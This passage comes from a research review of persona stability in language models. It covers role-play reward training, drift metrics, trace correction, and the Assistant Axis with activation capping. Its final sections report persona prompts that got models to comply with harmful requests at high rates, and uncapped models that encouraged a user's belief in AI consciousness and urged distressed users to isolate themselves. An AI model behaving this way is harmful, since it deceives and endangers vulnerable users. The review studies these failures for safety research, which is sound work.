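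### Rewarding psychological reasoning

*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), also uses rewards, but scores the whole thought process. Its template, Psy-CoT, has three steps. The character first takes in the scene and infers what the other person wants. It then reacts emotionally and decides how much of that emotion to show. Finally, it chooses a goal it would naturally pursue, even if the choice is impulsive or unwise.

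During training, each output y receives a reward

R(y) = αR_fmt + βR_think + γR_ans

where the three weights add up to one. The first term checks the format: both blocks must be present, the thinking block must have all three headings, and nothing may appear outside the blocks. If the format is wrong, the other two terms are zero. Otherwise, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scores the thinking and the reply from 0 to 1. For the thinking block, it looks for four things:

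- an accurate reading of the scene, the latest message and the speaker's hidden intentions
- an emotional reaction that comes from this character's history and flaws, including their blind spots
- a goal the character would really choose, not the best or safest one
- consistency

The paper describes the fourth as agreement between the thinking and the reply. But under the printed instructions, the judge scores the thinking block alone and checks only whether it contradicts itself. A separate prompt has the judge score the reply without considering the thinking. A model could therefore plan to comfort someone and then insult them without lowering its score. Such mismatches happen, as with o3 in the negotiations.

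The second part of the method, Role-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), changes how the model learns from the reward. Standard GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, generates several replies to one prompt and compares their rewards. If a reply scores above the group's average, training makes all its tokens more likely, including stock phrases that would suit any character. Xu and colleagues found that models kept producing such phrases while their rewards rose.

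RAPO therefore estimates how much the character's profile affects each token. It computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities without the profile and with it, and takes the difference:

sₜ = H(without profile) − H(with profile)

If the absolute value of sₜ is below 0.1, the token counts as generic and keeps a weight of 1. Otherwise, it gets a weight of 1 + |sₜ| in a successful reply, up to 1.2, and 1 − |sₜ| in an unsuccessful one, down to 0.9. For example, if the profile cuts the entropy at a token from 1.2 to 0.4, that token counts 20% more when the reply succeeds and 10% less when it fails.

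Entropy is an imperfect measure of the profile's influence. Suppose a model would write "yes" 90% of the time and "aye" 10% of the time, and a pirate's profile swaps those percentages. The profile has changed which word is more likely, but the entropy is 0.33 in both cases, so RAPO treats the token as generic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### Gains over no reasoning

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. CoSER scores whole simulated scenes between characters, while the other two benchmarks use trained judge models to score replies.

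| Training | CoSER | CharacterBench | CharacterEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.31 | 3.64 | 3.09 |
| RAPO without reasoning | 44.65 | 3.73 | 3.16 |
| GRPO with Psy-CoT | 45.82 | 3.68 | 3.29 |
| RAPO with Psy-CoT | 47.74 | 3.75 | 3.33 |

Comparing the second and fourth rows is the fairest test of reasoning because both models were trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Psy-CoT added 3.09 points on CoSER and 0.17 on CharacterEval, but only 0.02 on CharacterBench.

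RAPO with Psy-CoT raised the CoSER average but barely changed character fidelity, which was 37.42 before training and 37.50 after. Almost all of the gain in the average came from more human-like characters and better, more consistent stories. Fidelity rose more in Qwen3-4B (3.6 points) and Llama-3.1-8B (3.8 points), though ordinary GRPO did better than RAPO on fidelity in the Llama model.

Xu and colleagues tested Psy-CoT against one other reasoning method, CB-CoT, which is also designed for role-play and has the model fill in a form about the scene and the character's state. They didn't compare Psy-CoT with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With prompting alone, Psy-CoT raised Llama-3.3-70B's CoSER average by 5.2% and its CharacterBench average by 4.2% over direct replies, and outperformed CB-CoT. On Qwen2.5-14B, both methods lowered the CharacterBench score, from 3.77 to 3.68 with Psy-CoT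 and to 3.63 with CB-CoT. Reasoning can evidently make a smaller model worse at role-play even when the prompt keeps the reasoning focused on the character.

### Judges that may reward the trained style

Language models score most of these results, and they may give higher scores to replies that repeat the profile. At the end of RAR's answer, Cooper volunteers that he doesn't involve himself in "matters like the destruction of Earth". The user's question didn't mention Earth's destruction, which the profile lists as a subject he stays out of. Tang and colleagues count the line as correctly following the profile.

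Xu and colleagues give a similar example with Dr Selene Orrick, a geologist exploring an alien cave. The untrained model had her lead the way and tell the others to stay close. After RAPO, her "amber eyes narrow" and she touches the scar on her nose, all in one stage direction. Xu and colleagues cite these details as evidence that the reply is grounded in her character. A judge comparing the reply with the profile will find more matches, but a reader might find her less convincing if she keeps displaying her own description.

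Training a model on one judge's scores can also lower the scores it gets from another judge. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B's character fidelity on CoSER, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, fell from 37.42 to 34.45, even though the training reward from the Qwen judge included character consistency. RAPO avoided the drop but brought no real improvement.

People also preferred RAPO's output, so the gains are unlikely to be limited to automatic judges. Five doctoral students compared scenes based on 20 CoSER samples for each of three models. RAPO won 70% of comparisons with the untrained models and 55% to 60% of those with other reinforcement learning methods. But the students judged by the same four criteria that the training had rewarded in replies, so the test doesn't show whether readers with other expectations would agree.

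SocialBench scores depend less on a judge's preferences because most of the benchmark is multiple choice. RAR improved only on group behaviour there, which does not show that it improves role-play in general.

### Single replies and long conversations

None of the three main studies measures persona drift. Feng and colleagues mostly score one reply or choice at a time. CharacterBench includes memory across turns, and CoSER covers whole scenes, but neither result shows whether the character weakens from beginning to end. Suppose a persona's score starts at 4.0 and falls by 0.1 every turn. If training raised the starting score to 4.5, every reply would score 0.5 higher, but the score would still fall by 0.1 every turn.

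Unlike these studies, *ANIMASK* (2026) measures drift over the course of a simulated story. It scores a character's knowledge, relationships and traits throughout and fits a slope to each run's scores. With an explicit persona, average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median slope was zero for all six models. Without one, the models first inferred the character from the story and then moved away from the intended persona as the transcript grew. Applying this measure to RAR or RAPO would show whether in-character reasoning slows drift or only raises the starting score.

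A model can also keep a character's voice while giving up the character's views. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) had models play people from the past and challenged them on false beliefs common in those people's time. After ordinary fine-tuning on a persona, Llama 3.3 70B defended those beliefs only 14% of the time, and it often retracted them while still speaking in character. A deeper form of character training raised the rate to 62%. Most benchmarks of single replies would miss this problem, because every reply could sound in character.

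The three studies report little about variation between runs. Their main tables give one score per model and benchmark with no measure of spread, so a difference as small as Psy-CoT's 0.02 on CharacterBench could be due to chance. When Feng and colleagues write that reasoning increases "instability", they mean that scores rise less smoothly with model size. Reasoning increased the spread of questionnaire answers in PERSIST, so reasoning in character could both improve a persona on average and make it less predictable.

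### Effects on other tasks

All the benchmarks in the three studies test role-play, so they can't show whether the training makes a model worse at mathematics, coding or factual questions. There is reason to expect some decline, because the Psy-CoT prompt calls for biases and strategically poor choices, and the reward reinforces them. Those traits suit a character like a reckless pirate, but they are a problem in a role that requires correct answers, such as a tutor.

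*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) proposes a better way to evaluate this. It gives models a professional or social role and a real task, and scores the portrayal separately from the quality of the work. It also checks whether models meet requirements that should hold in any role, such as following explicit instructions and not inventing specific facts. With a single role-play score, a model could score well for its portrayal despite failing those requirements.

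A limited search found no 2026 study that repeats Feng and colleagues' comparison with newer models. Evidence from a related task suggests that the harm isn't universal. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models imitated individual survey respondents with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points in any model. It also brought the spread of answers closer to that of real people, most clearly in Gemma 4, where the variance rose from 83% to 93% of the human level.

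### Whether temperature would help

The search also found no study that trains a model to reason in character and then compares temperatures. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) comes closest in design. It varies temperature and reasoning effort for simulated survey respondents but leaves temperature at the default whenever it changes the effort. Its results can show the effect of each setting, but not whether a lower temperature helps more when a model reasons for longer.

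Studies of temperature alone mostly find small effects on average behaviour. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, none of the 11 models' scores differed significantly between temperature zero and the model's recommended temperature. Turning reasoning on left 90% to 97% of the choices unchanged. *CoBRA* (2025) adjusted how strongly Mistral-7B showed a social bias, either through the prompt or through the model's internal activity. The adjustment worked equally well at every temperature from 0.1 to 1, but the researchers counted any difference under half a point on a five-point scale as equivalent. Most of the temperature effects on personality scores described earlier are smaller than that.

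According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), DeepSeek's documentation states that its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but that the setting has no effect. So researchers who want to repeat the role-play tests on R1 at different temperatures would have to run the open model themselves.

RAPO's training results also suggest that less randomness does not always make a character more stable. Under GRPO, the model's average token entropy fell steadily towards zero, so its outputs became more predictable. Under RAPO, entropy rose from about 1.3 to 2.0 before levelling off, yet this model scored higher for character fidelity. RAPO is designed partly to keep the model trying out words that suit the character.

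A lower temperature could undo some of that. Suppose a pirate's profile raises the probability of "aye" from 5% to 40% at a temperature of 1, with "yes" making up the other 60%. At 0.6, the probability of "aye" falls to 34%, and with greedy decoding the pirate always says "yes". The replies would be more consistent but sound less like a pirate.

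## Correcting the steps of a reasoning trace

Training a model to reason in character shapes all its traces in advance. Researchers have also tried to check the individual steps of a trace and repair the ones that go wrong. This requires recognising a wrong step, which is hard when the question has no correct answer.

### Turning a trace into a sequence of values

Many chat assistants store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such facts change a model's reasoning even when they are irrelevant to the question.

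The paper's "persona" cues are facts about the user, not the character the model presents. A model could keep the same polite, cautious manner while giving more weight to feelings and less to legal risk. Each test was also a single question, so persona drift could not develop over a long conversation. The method is still useful here because it detects a change in reasoning without needing a correct answer, which studies of a model's own persona also need to do.

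It has four steps:

1. Ask the model one of 422 questions that involve a trade-off, such as whether the user was wrong to ask a neighbour if her children were adopted. The model writes its reasoning as separate steps and then answers.
2. Ask again with a line about the user in front, such as "I have a distinctive nose."
3. Have another model, Qwen3-235B, give each step one of 11 value labels. They include "ethical responsibility", "security and stability" and "emotional depth and authentic connection".
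4. Measure how far the two sequences of labels differ.

For the last step, Fang and colleagues use dynamic time warping (DTW), a method for comparing sequences that move at different speeds. It pairs up the labels of the two traces in order, and one label may pair with several neighbours in the other trace. A pair costs 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. DTW finds the cheapest pairing, and the drift score is

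drift = lowest total cost / number of steps in the longer trace

Suppose the labels are E (ethical responsibility), S (security) and D (emotional depth). The trace without the user fact is E, E, S, and the trace with it is E, S, D. The cheapest pairing is:

| Without the fact | With the fact | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| E (step 1) | E (step 1) | 0 |
| E (step 2) | E (step 1) | 0 |
| S (step 3) | S (step 2) | 0 |
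| S (step 3) | D (step 3) | 1 |

The drift score is 1/3, or 0.33. Comparing the traces position by position would give 0.67, because the second trace reaches S one step earlier.

DTW ignores how many times in a row a label repeats, so the sequences E, E, S and E, S, S have a drift score of zero. Fang and colleagues therefore use a second measure, SRI, which also counts how often each label appears and gives this pair a score of 0.31. The two measures ranked the test conditions almost identically.

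The labels are less reliable than the paper's main text suggests. The main text reports over 83% agreement between labelling models, but the appendix gives 75% to 80%. When Qwen3-235B labelled the same steps twice, it gave the same label 91% of the time. If the label changes are independent across steps, relabelling would change at least one label in about a quarter of three-step traces. This noise affects every condition, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

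### How much an irrelevant fact matters

The researchers generally used a temperature of 0.7, so two traces from the same prompt could differ by chance. They measured this difference with nothing added to the prompt and used it as a noise floor. They then tested the effect of adding irrelevant facts. For comparison, they also added text with no content, which should have no effect, and descriptions of major life events, which should have a large one. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

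| Text before the question | Example | Rise in DTW drift above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| No content | "Uh," or a blank space | 11% (not significant) |
| Irrelevant fact about the user | "I have a distinctive nose." | about 30% to 50% |
| Major life event | Several sentences about a divorce | 78% |

All ten categories of user facts raised drift significantly in all four models tested. Fang and colleagues measured each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The effects ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 for Qwen3-4B, 0.77 to 0.90 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means 64% of traces with a user fact drift more than the average trace without one, and a d of 0.98 means 84% do. They call the effects medium to large, but a medium effect conventionally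 starts at 0.5, and all the effects for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B were smaller than that.

Some of the rise could come from the length of the added text, because the controls (a blank space or "Uh,") are much shorter than a sentence about the user, and the life events are longer still. An irrelevant sentence, such as one about a museum's opening hours, would have been a better comparison. Content does seem to matter, because statements about being transgender or disabled usually caused more drift than statements about age or education.

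A lower temperature would probably reduce the noise floor, but the user fact would still be in the prompt. Cohen's d could even increase, since the same shift would be divided by a smaller spread.

### Training the shift away

Fang and colleagues tried to reduce this drift in three small open models. One approach used GRPO to reward a model for following the required format and for matching the value labels of a good reference answer despite an irrelevant fact in the prompt. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The better response was helpful and noted that the fact was irrelevant. The table shows one version of each approach, and the DPO version also trained on general preference data.

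| Model | Training | DTW drift | GSM8K accuracy | Prompts with every instruction followed | Helpfulness (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.242 | 93.9% | 52.9% | 2.50 |
| | GRPO | 0.229 | 94.2% | 52.9% | 2.66 |
| | DPO | 0.204 | 95.0% | 46.8% | 2.79 |
| Phi-4-mini | None | 0.249 | 83.4% | 28.7% | 2.88 |
| | GRPO | 0.215 | 81.1% | 26.1% | 3.60 |
| | DPO | 0.234 | 87.3% | 33.6% | 2.95 |
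| Gemma2-2B | None | 0.309 | 44.9% | 19.0% | 2.33 |
| | GRPO | 0.261 | 47.7% | 20.2% | 3.40 |
| | DPO | 0.223 | 53.6% | 17.8% | 2.44 |

Both methods reduced drift in every model, but their side effects varied. DPO made Qwen worse at following instructions, and GRPO made Phi worse at mathematics. A version of GRPO that also penalised SRI produced the largest reduction. It cut Gemma's drift to 0.186, but Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell from 55.3% to 50.0%.

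Part of the improvement may only reflect traces becoming more uniform. When Fang and colleagues rewarded Qwen for low DTW drift alone, its score fell from 0.242 to 0.239. Adding the reward for correct formatting brought it down to 0.229. A fixed layout could make all of a model's traces more alike, with or without a user fact. The results for the trained models don't include a new noise floor, which would have shown whether this happened.

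A lower drift score also didn't always mean that a model ignored the user fact. Human raters judged whether responses were free of the fact's influence. DPO raised the share of uninfluenced responses by 3 to 12 percentage points, but GRPO lowered it by 15 points in Phi, even though Phi's drift score had fallen.

In one of the paper's own examples, a user who is "conventionally attractive" asks the question about the neighbour's children. Adding this fact to the prompt changed all of the untrained model's labels and flipped its verdict on whether the user was wrong from "yes" to "no". After training, the labels and the verdict returned to the original ones, which is a complete success by the drift score. But the trained trace speculated that being attractive might have led the user to ask, although the untrained trace had never mentioned the user's looks.

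### Editing a trace while the model writes it

When a task has a fixed procedure, software can check each step against it. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) did this for the diagnosis of hearing loss in *Answer Engineering*. Sudden sensorineural hearing loss, which comes from damage to the inner ear or nerve, needs urgent treatment, often with steroids. Conductive hearing loss comes from a blockage or fault in the outer or middle ear. In the Weber test, a doctor holds a vibrating tuning fork against the middle of the patient's head. The sound is louder in the good ear if the loss is sensorineural and in the bad ear if it is conductive.

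Their software applies rules written by experts while the model generates text:

1. It watches for a phrase that breaks a rule. For example, a model might note that the left ear is affected and the sound is louder on the right, then begin to conclude that the loss is "conductive".
2. It replaces the phrase with wording from an expert, or goes back and has the model try other continuations until one passes. If several options are valid, it chooses the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Some rules also add a required sentence.
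3. It lets the model continue from the edited text, exactly as if the model had written the corrected version itself.

Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia tested Meditron3-8B, a medical model, on 1,000 artificial cases of each condition. A response counted as correct if it recommended steroids for sensorineural loss or did not recommend them for conductive loss.

| Method | Correct, sensorineural | Correct, conductive | Average |
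|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.5% | 1.6% | 28.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% | 42.0% |
| Expert wording only | 33.7% | – | – |
| Rejecting and retrying steps only | 40.3% | – | – |
| All types of edit | 83.5% | 77.9% | 80.7% |

Every run used greedy decoding, so a lower temperature could not have prevented the original errors. Editing the trace nearly doubled the average score, but it took 2.8 times as long as ordinary reasoning on the sensorineural cases and 1.3 times as long on the conductive ones.

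However, Meditron's average with ordinary reasoning was very low, below the 50% that a model would get by recommending steroids to everyone. The rules also contain much of the knowledge needed to solve these cases. They never mention steroids, but one adds that sudden sensorineural loss "requires urgent treatment". The gain on conductive cases is important because rules that only pushed the model towards steroids would have lowered that score.

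Editing a step did not always redirect the model's reasoning. The software made an average of 17 edits per sensorineural case. In one of these cases, the model began by naming its diagnosis, and the software rejected three versions of that opening before the model described the patient first. In other cases, the model continued from a neutral opening but returned to a premature conclusion a few sentences later. In a small pilot with a weaker model, frequent corrections sometimes made the responses repetitive or inconsistent, even when the final decision was right.

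This kind of editing also requires control over generation, so it would not work on a hosted model that rejects prefilled replies.

### Stopping a trace that has lost its way

A simpler intervention is to end the reasoning. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* describes a method that needs neither expert rules nor extra training. It is based on the observation that a struggling model often writes many uncertain words such as "wait" and "but". The software tracks the ratio

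deviation = average entropy of the last 512 tokens / average entropy of the trace so far

If uncertainty has averaged 0.20 over the trace and 0.45 over the last 512 tokens, the ratio is 2.25. Once the ratio exceeds 2.0, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. The ratio adjusts for models and problems that produce more uncertainty throughout. The software checks it only at natural breaks in the text. Checking after every token lowered one model's average accuracy from 75.5% to 72.7%.

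The researchers tested eight models on mathematics and science questions with greedy decoding. Average accuracy rose in all of them, by about 4 percentage points, while traces became only 1% to 8% shorter. Some scores fell, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on science questions, which dropped from 32.3% to 24.8%. A rival method that skips the reasoning phase lowered average accuracy by 8 to 14 points in the four models tested with it, so the timing of the stop matters.

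Entropy usually falls once a model starts looping, so the monitor would probably miss a loop that the repetition check used by Alimaskina and colleagues would catch. It would also miss a persona that changes smoothly, without hesitation. For example, a coding assistant that confidently names its favourite programming language may have drifted without any rise in entropy.

### Why a character is harder to specify

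OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models are generally poor at following instructions about the form of their reasoning, so developers may not be able to replace these correction methods with a prompt. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many models appear to follow an instruction in their answer but break it in their trace, and it explores training on synthetic traces as a remedy. A persona prompt may therefore affect a model's answers more than its reasoning.

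In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), limiting the length of the chain of thought on mathematics problems improved instruction-following but reduced accuracy. A persona prompt is also an instruction, so the same limit might help a model keep to its persona, but the study did not test personas.

To correct a reasoning step, software needs a description of an acceptable one. A medical protocol can provide this. For example, if a tuning fork sounds louder in the good ear, the next sentence must not conclude that the hearing loss is conductive, and a program can check for that mistake. There is no such protocol for playing a gruff ship's captain. An apology might break his character in one scene and reveal a new side of it in another, and a rule against apologies would prevent both. Role-Aware Reasoning trains on a teacher model's traces instead of using written rules, but this makes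 the teacher's portrayal of the character the standard.

DRIFTLENS uses the model's reasoning without the extra text as its standard, which works because the researchers chose facts that should make no difference. Researchers could test a persona similarly by asking a question on its own and again after a long, unrelated conversation. But the earlier conversation often should matter. A captain who has just lost his ship should reason differently about the next voyage, and training him to match his original trace would make him consistent by teaching him to ignore the loss.

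Some parts of a persona resemble a protocol. A customer's agent must not offer the seller's goods, and a tutor may have to let a student try a problem before explaining it. Software could check for violations of such rules while the model reasons, but it would also have to check the reply, because a model can state its role correctly in its trace and then abandon it in the reply, as o3 did in one negotiation.

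## Tracking and limiting persona changes inside the model

A persona is hard to describe in rules that software can check, but it may show up as a pattern in a model's internal activity. At each token, every layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer uses as input. If these numbers differ consistently between personas, researchers can use the difference to measure a persona and to change it before the model outputs the next token.

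### A persona as a direction

To find the pattern, researchers have a model answer many questions under a prompt that calls for a character and again under one that discourages it. They average the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean activation in character − mean activation out of character

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Projecting a later activation a onto v measures how far it lies in that direction:

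s = ⟨v, a⟩ / ‖v‖

Here ⟨v, a⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in v and a, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the average activations are (4, 5) in character and (1, 1) out of character, then v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4), with length 5. A later activation of (2, 1) has a projection of (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and one of (3, 3) has a projection of (9 + 12) / 5 = 4.2, so the second is closer to the character.

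The direction v captures every difference between the two sets of answers, so if the character also wrote shorter sentences, v would partly measure sentence length.

### Changes during a chain of thought

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tracked eight such directions while models reasoned. "Polylogue" is their name for the record of all eight projections over time. They call the directions personas, but each represents a part of problem solving, based on a 1985 theory of how people solve mathematics problems. The eight are the interpreter (restating the question), analyst (finding its structure), planner (outlining an approach), solver (carrying it out), explorer (trying alternatives), verifier (checking results), monitor (tracking progress and confusion) and arbiter (committing to an answer).

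The researchers tested three reasoning models and one ordinary model on 2,660 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. On average, the interpreter direction was strongest at the start of a response and the arbiter direction at the end, with the explorer and solver directions active in between. All the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause these shifts and a lower temperature would not have removed them.

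To compare the activations with the text, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B label each paragraph with one of the eight personas. They ranked the directions by their projections in each paragraph. A paragraph scored 1 if the labelled persona ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. A random ranking would average 0.34. The table compares the activation-based rankings with a rule that always ranks the most common labels first, and also shows the results of a steering experiment.

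| Model | Match with labels, simple rule | Match with labels, activations | Accuracy, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% → 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% → 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% → 48.8% |

The activations beat the simple rule in only two models. One possible reason is that the eight directions overlap and amount to only about two to four independent ones. Another is that, for the reasoning models, the researchers computed the directions from the text after the trace but applied them to the trace itself.

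The projections helped predict whether an answer was correct, but projections onto eight random directions did about as well, so the useful information does not depend on what the directions mean. In the DeepSeek model, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was high monitor activity at the last token. Herrmann and colleagues read this as a model still checking its reasoning when it should have settled on an answer. A simpler explanation may be that some responses were cut off, since they were limited to 3,072 tokens and reasoning models often write more. The last token of a truncated response would fall in the middle of the reasoning, and the answer would probably be missing.

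In the steering experiment, the researchers added or subtracted directions in particular paragraphs, guided by the five strongest predictors for each model. Accuracy rose in three models and fell by 14.5 points in the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning. With 504 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gains for Qwen and DeepSeek could be due to chance, but Phi-4-reasoning's loss is too large for that. The researchers had chosen the steering layer and strength using a different set of personas, which may have contributed to the loss.

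These changes within a trace are not persona drift. A ship's captain who reads a chart, plots a course and then checks it is still the same captain, and Herrmann and colleagues say that the directions don't represent separate agents. To detect drift, researchers would need a direction for the persona's character and would have to compare projections onto it at the same stage of reasoning in different contexts. If the projection during planning were lower after a long conversation than after a short one, the persona would have drifted. A drop that occurred whenever the model moved from planning to exploring, whatever the context, would only reflect a change in its mode of reasoning.

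### How the Assistant Axis is found

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction of this kind for the default assistant character. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps with each:

1. Draw up a list of 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each role. Write 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
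2. Collect 1,200 answers for each role, and 1,200 more from the model as its ordinary self.
3. Have another model judge whether each answer plays the role fully, partly or not at all, and discard the answers that don't.
4. Average the activations for each role over all the tokens in its answers.
5. Subtract the average of the fully played roles from the average for the default assistant.

The last step produces the Assistant Axis. The researchers checked it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction of variation among the roles ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay close to the evaluator end, and the direction was similar to the Assistant Axis.

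When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more often took on a role completely. For example, when Qwen3-32B was asked its name while playing a debugger, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model, but after the push it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

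Part of the axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. When the researchers pushed base models towards the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" by describing the work of therapists, consultants and similar professions.

The evaluators and analysts at the assistant end of the axis resemble some of the reasoning modes that Herrmann and colleagues tracked. A trace might therefore shift towards that end when the model goes from exploring ideas to checking them, even if its character stays the same. Anyone using the axis to look for drift would have to allow for this.

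### Conversations that move a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested when models leave the assistant end by having three other models, including GPT-5, play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each user model held 100 conversations with each tested model on each of four subjects. Coding and writing mostly kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved them away from it, whichever model played the user. Ding and colleagues found more change during coding, but they scored the tone of replies in much longer sessions.

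In the conversations, requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in their usual persona. They moved away from it when a user disclosed something painful, pressed them to describe their inner experience or asked for writing in a particular voice. Movement along the axis isn't always a fault, since a model that writes in a rough, ironic voice on request has done what the user wanted.

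The latest user message mattered more than the model's previous position. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Much of the apparent drift may therefore be a response to what the user has just written. If users disclose more as a conversation about their problems goes on, the projection will fall even if length itself has no effect. Sending the same message at the second turn of some conversations and the fifteenth turn of others would separate the effect of the message from the effect of length.

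Movement along the axis can also reverse. In one test, the first message gave Qwen3-32B an unscrupulous character, and the model's projection dropped. Requests for ordinary explanations gradually brought the projection back up. The model had always complied with earlier harmful requests, but after that it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

### What a model's position predicts

Lu and colleagues next tested whether a model's position predicts harmful behaviour. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. Models complied more often when their opening reply was further from the assistant end. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in how often a model gave harmful answers.

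The prediction works better near the assistant end of the axis, where models very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther away, the result depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied more often. A low projection therefore shows that the model has left its default persona, but not which persona has replaced it.

### How activation capping works

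Activation capping keeps a model from moving too far from the assistant end. It requires some preparation and then runs at every token:

1. Compute the Assistant Axis v separately for each layer, scaled to a length of one.
2. Project a large set of stored responses onto it. Lu and colleagues used 912,000, from models playing many characters as well as their ordinary selves.
3. Set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of these projections fall below.
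4. As the model runs, compute the projection of each activation h in a chosen group of layers.
5. If the projection is below τ, add just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, leave the activation alone.

The last two steps amount to one formula:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The direction v in the earlier example is (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of one. With τ = 3, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is 1 too low. The formula adds v once, giving (2.6, 1.8), which has a projection of exactly 3. Despite its name, capping sets a minimum here, so the activation (3, 3) stays the same because its projection is 4.2.

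Capping had to cover several layers at once to have a useful effect. Lu and colleagues compared different groups of layers and four thresholds in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, with the threshold at the 25th percentile in both models.

Capping may act more often than Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, implies when it describes the method as light-touch and says it leaves most behaviour untouched. According to the paper, the 25th percentile, which is used as the threshold, is close to the default assistant's average projection. If the assistant's projections are spread evenly around that average, about half of its ordinary responses fall below the threshold. Capping would adjust all of these, though many of the corrections would be small.

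### Harmful responses and benchmark scores

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that try to get harmful answers by giving the model a character likely to comply. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65–89% of these prompts, compared with at most 4.5% when they received the harmful question alone.

The paper reports a reduction of nearly 60%, but Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives figures for each model that support the lower estimate. The table includes these figures and two of the article's benchmark scores.

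| Test | Model | Without capping | With capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | Qwen3-32B | 83% | 41% |
| Harmful responses | Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen3-32B | 81% | 83% |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 84.1% |

Capping roughly halved the harmful responses in both models, but the capped models still gave harmful answers to at least a third of the prompts.

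Lu and colleagues checked for side effects using 541 problems from IFEval, which tests instruction-following, 1,400 from MMLU-Pro, 1,000 from GSM8K and 171 from EQ-Bench. They report that the best settings did not reduce performance, and that certain settings slightly improved it on some benchmarks.

The small gains could easily be noise. The standard error of Qwen's GSM8K score is about 1.2 points, and performance was consistently 2% to 3% lower when the researchers ran their evaluations in vLLM instead of another library. They also chose the settings partly by adding up the changes on all four benchmarks, so a loss on one could cancel a gain on another. They chose the settings using the same kinds of test that they report, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new prompts.

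They also replayed several long conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious, and the uncapped model encouraged the belief even after the user said their relatives were worried. The capped model expressed more doubt. When users were in emotional distress, uncapped models encouraged them to withdraw from other people, while capped models suggested seeking support from others.

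These replays show that capping can change the course of a long conversation, but they are individual examples. The user's messages also stayed the same, although a real user would have responded differently to the more cautious replies.

None of the four benchmarks tests role-play. Because the axis separates the default assistant from other characters, capping could make an assigned persona less stable. For example, a gruff ship's captain lies far from the assistant end, so every correction would make him more like a polite consultant. With capping on, Qwen still accepted a role while refusing the harmful requests or suggesting legal alternatives, so the effect may be only partial. Developers could instead try capping along a direction computed for the captain, with a threshold taken from replies that portray him convincingly.

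### Whether the results apply to long reasoning

Lu and colleagues turned off Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, and the other two models had no reasoning training. None of the results on drift or capping come from a model that wrote a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the lack of any frontier model.

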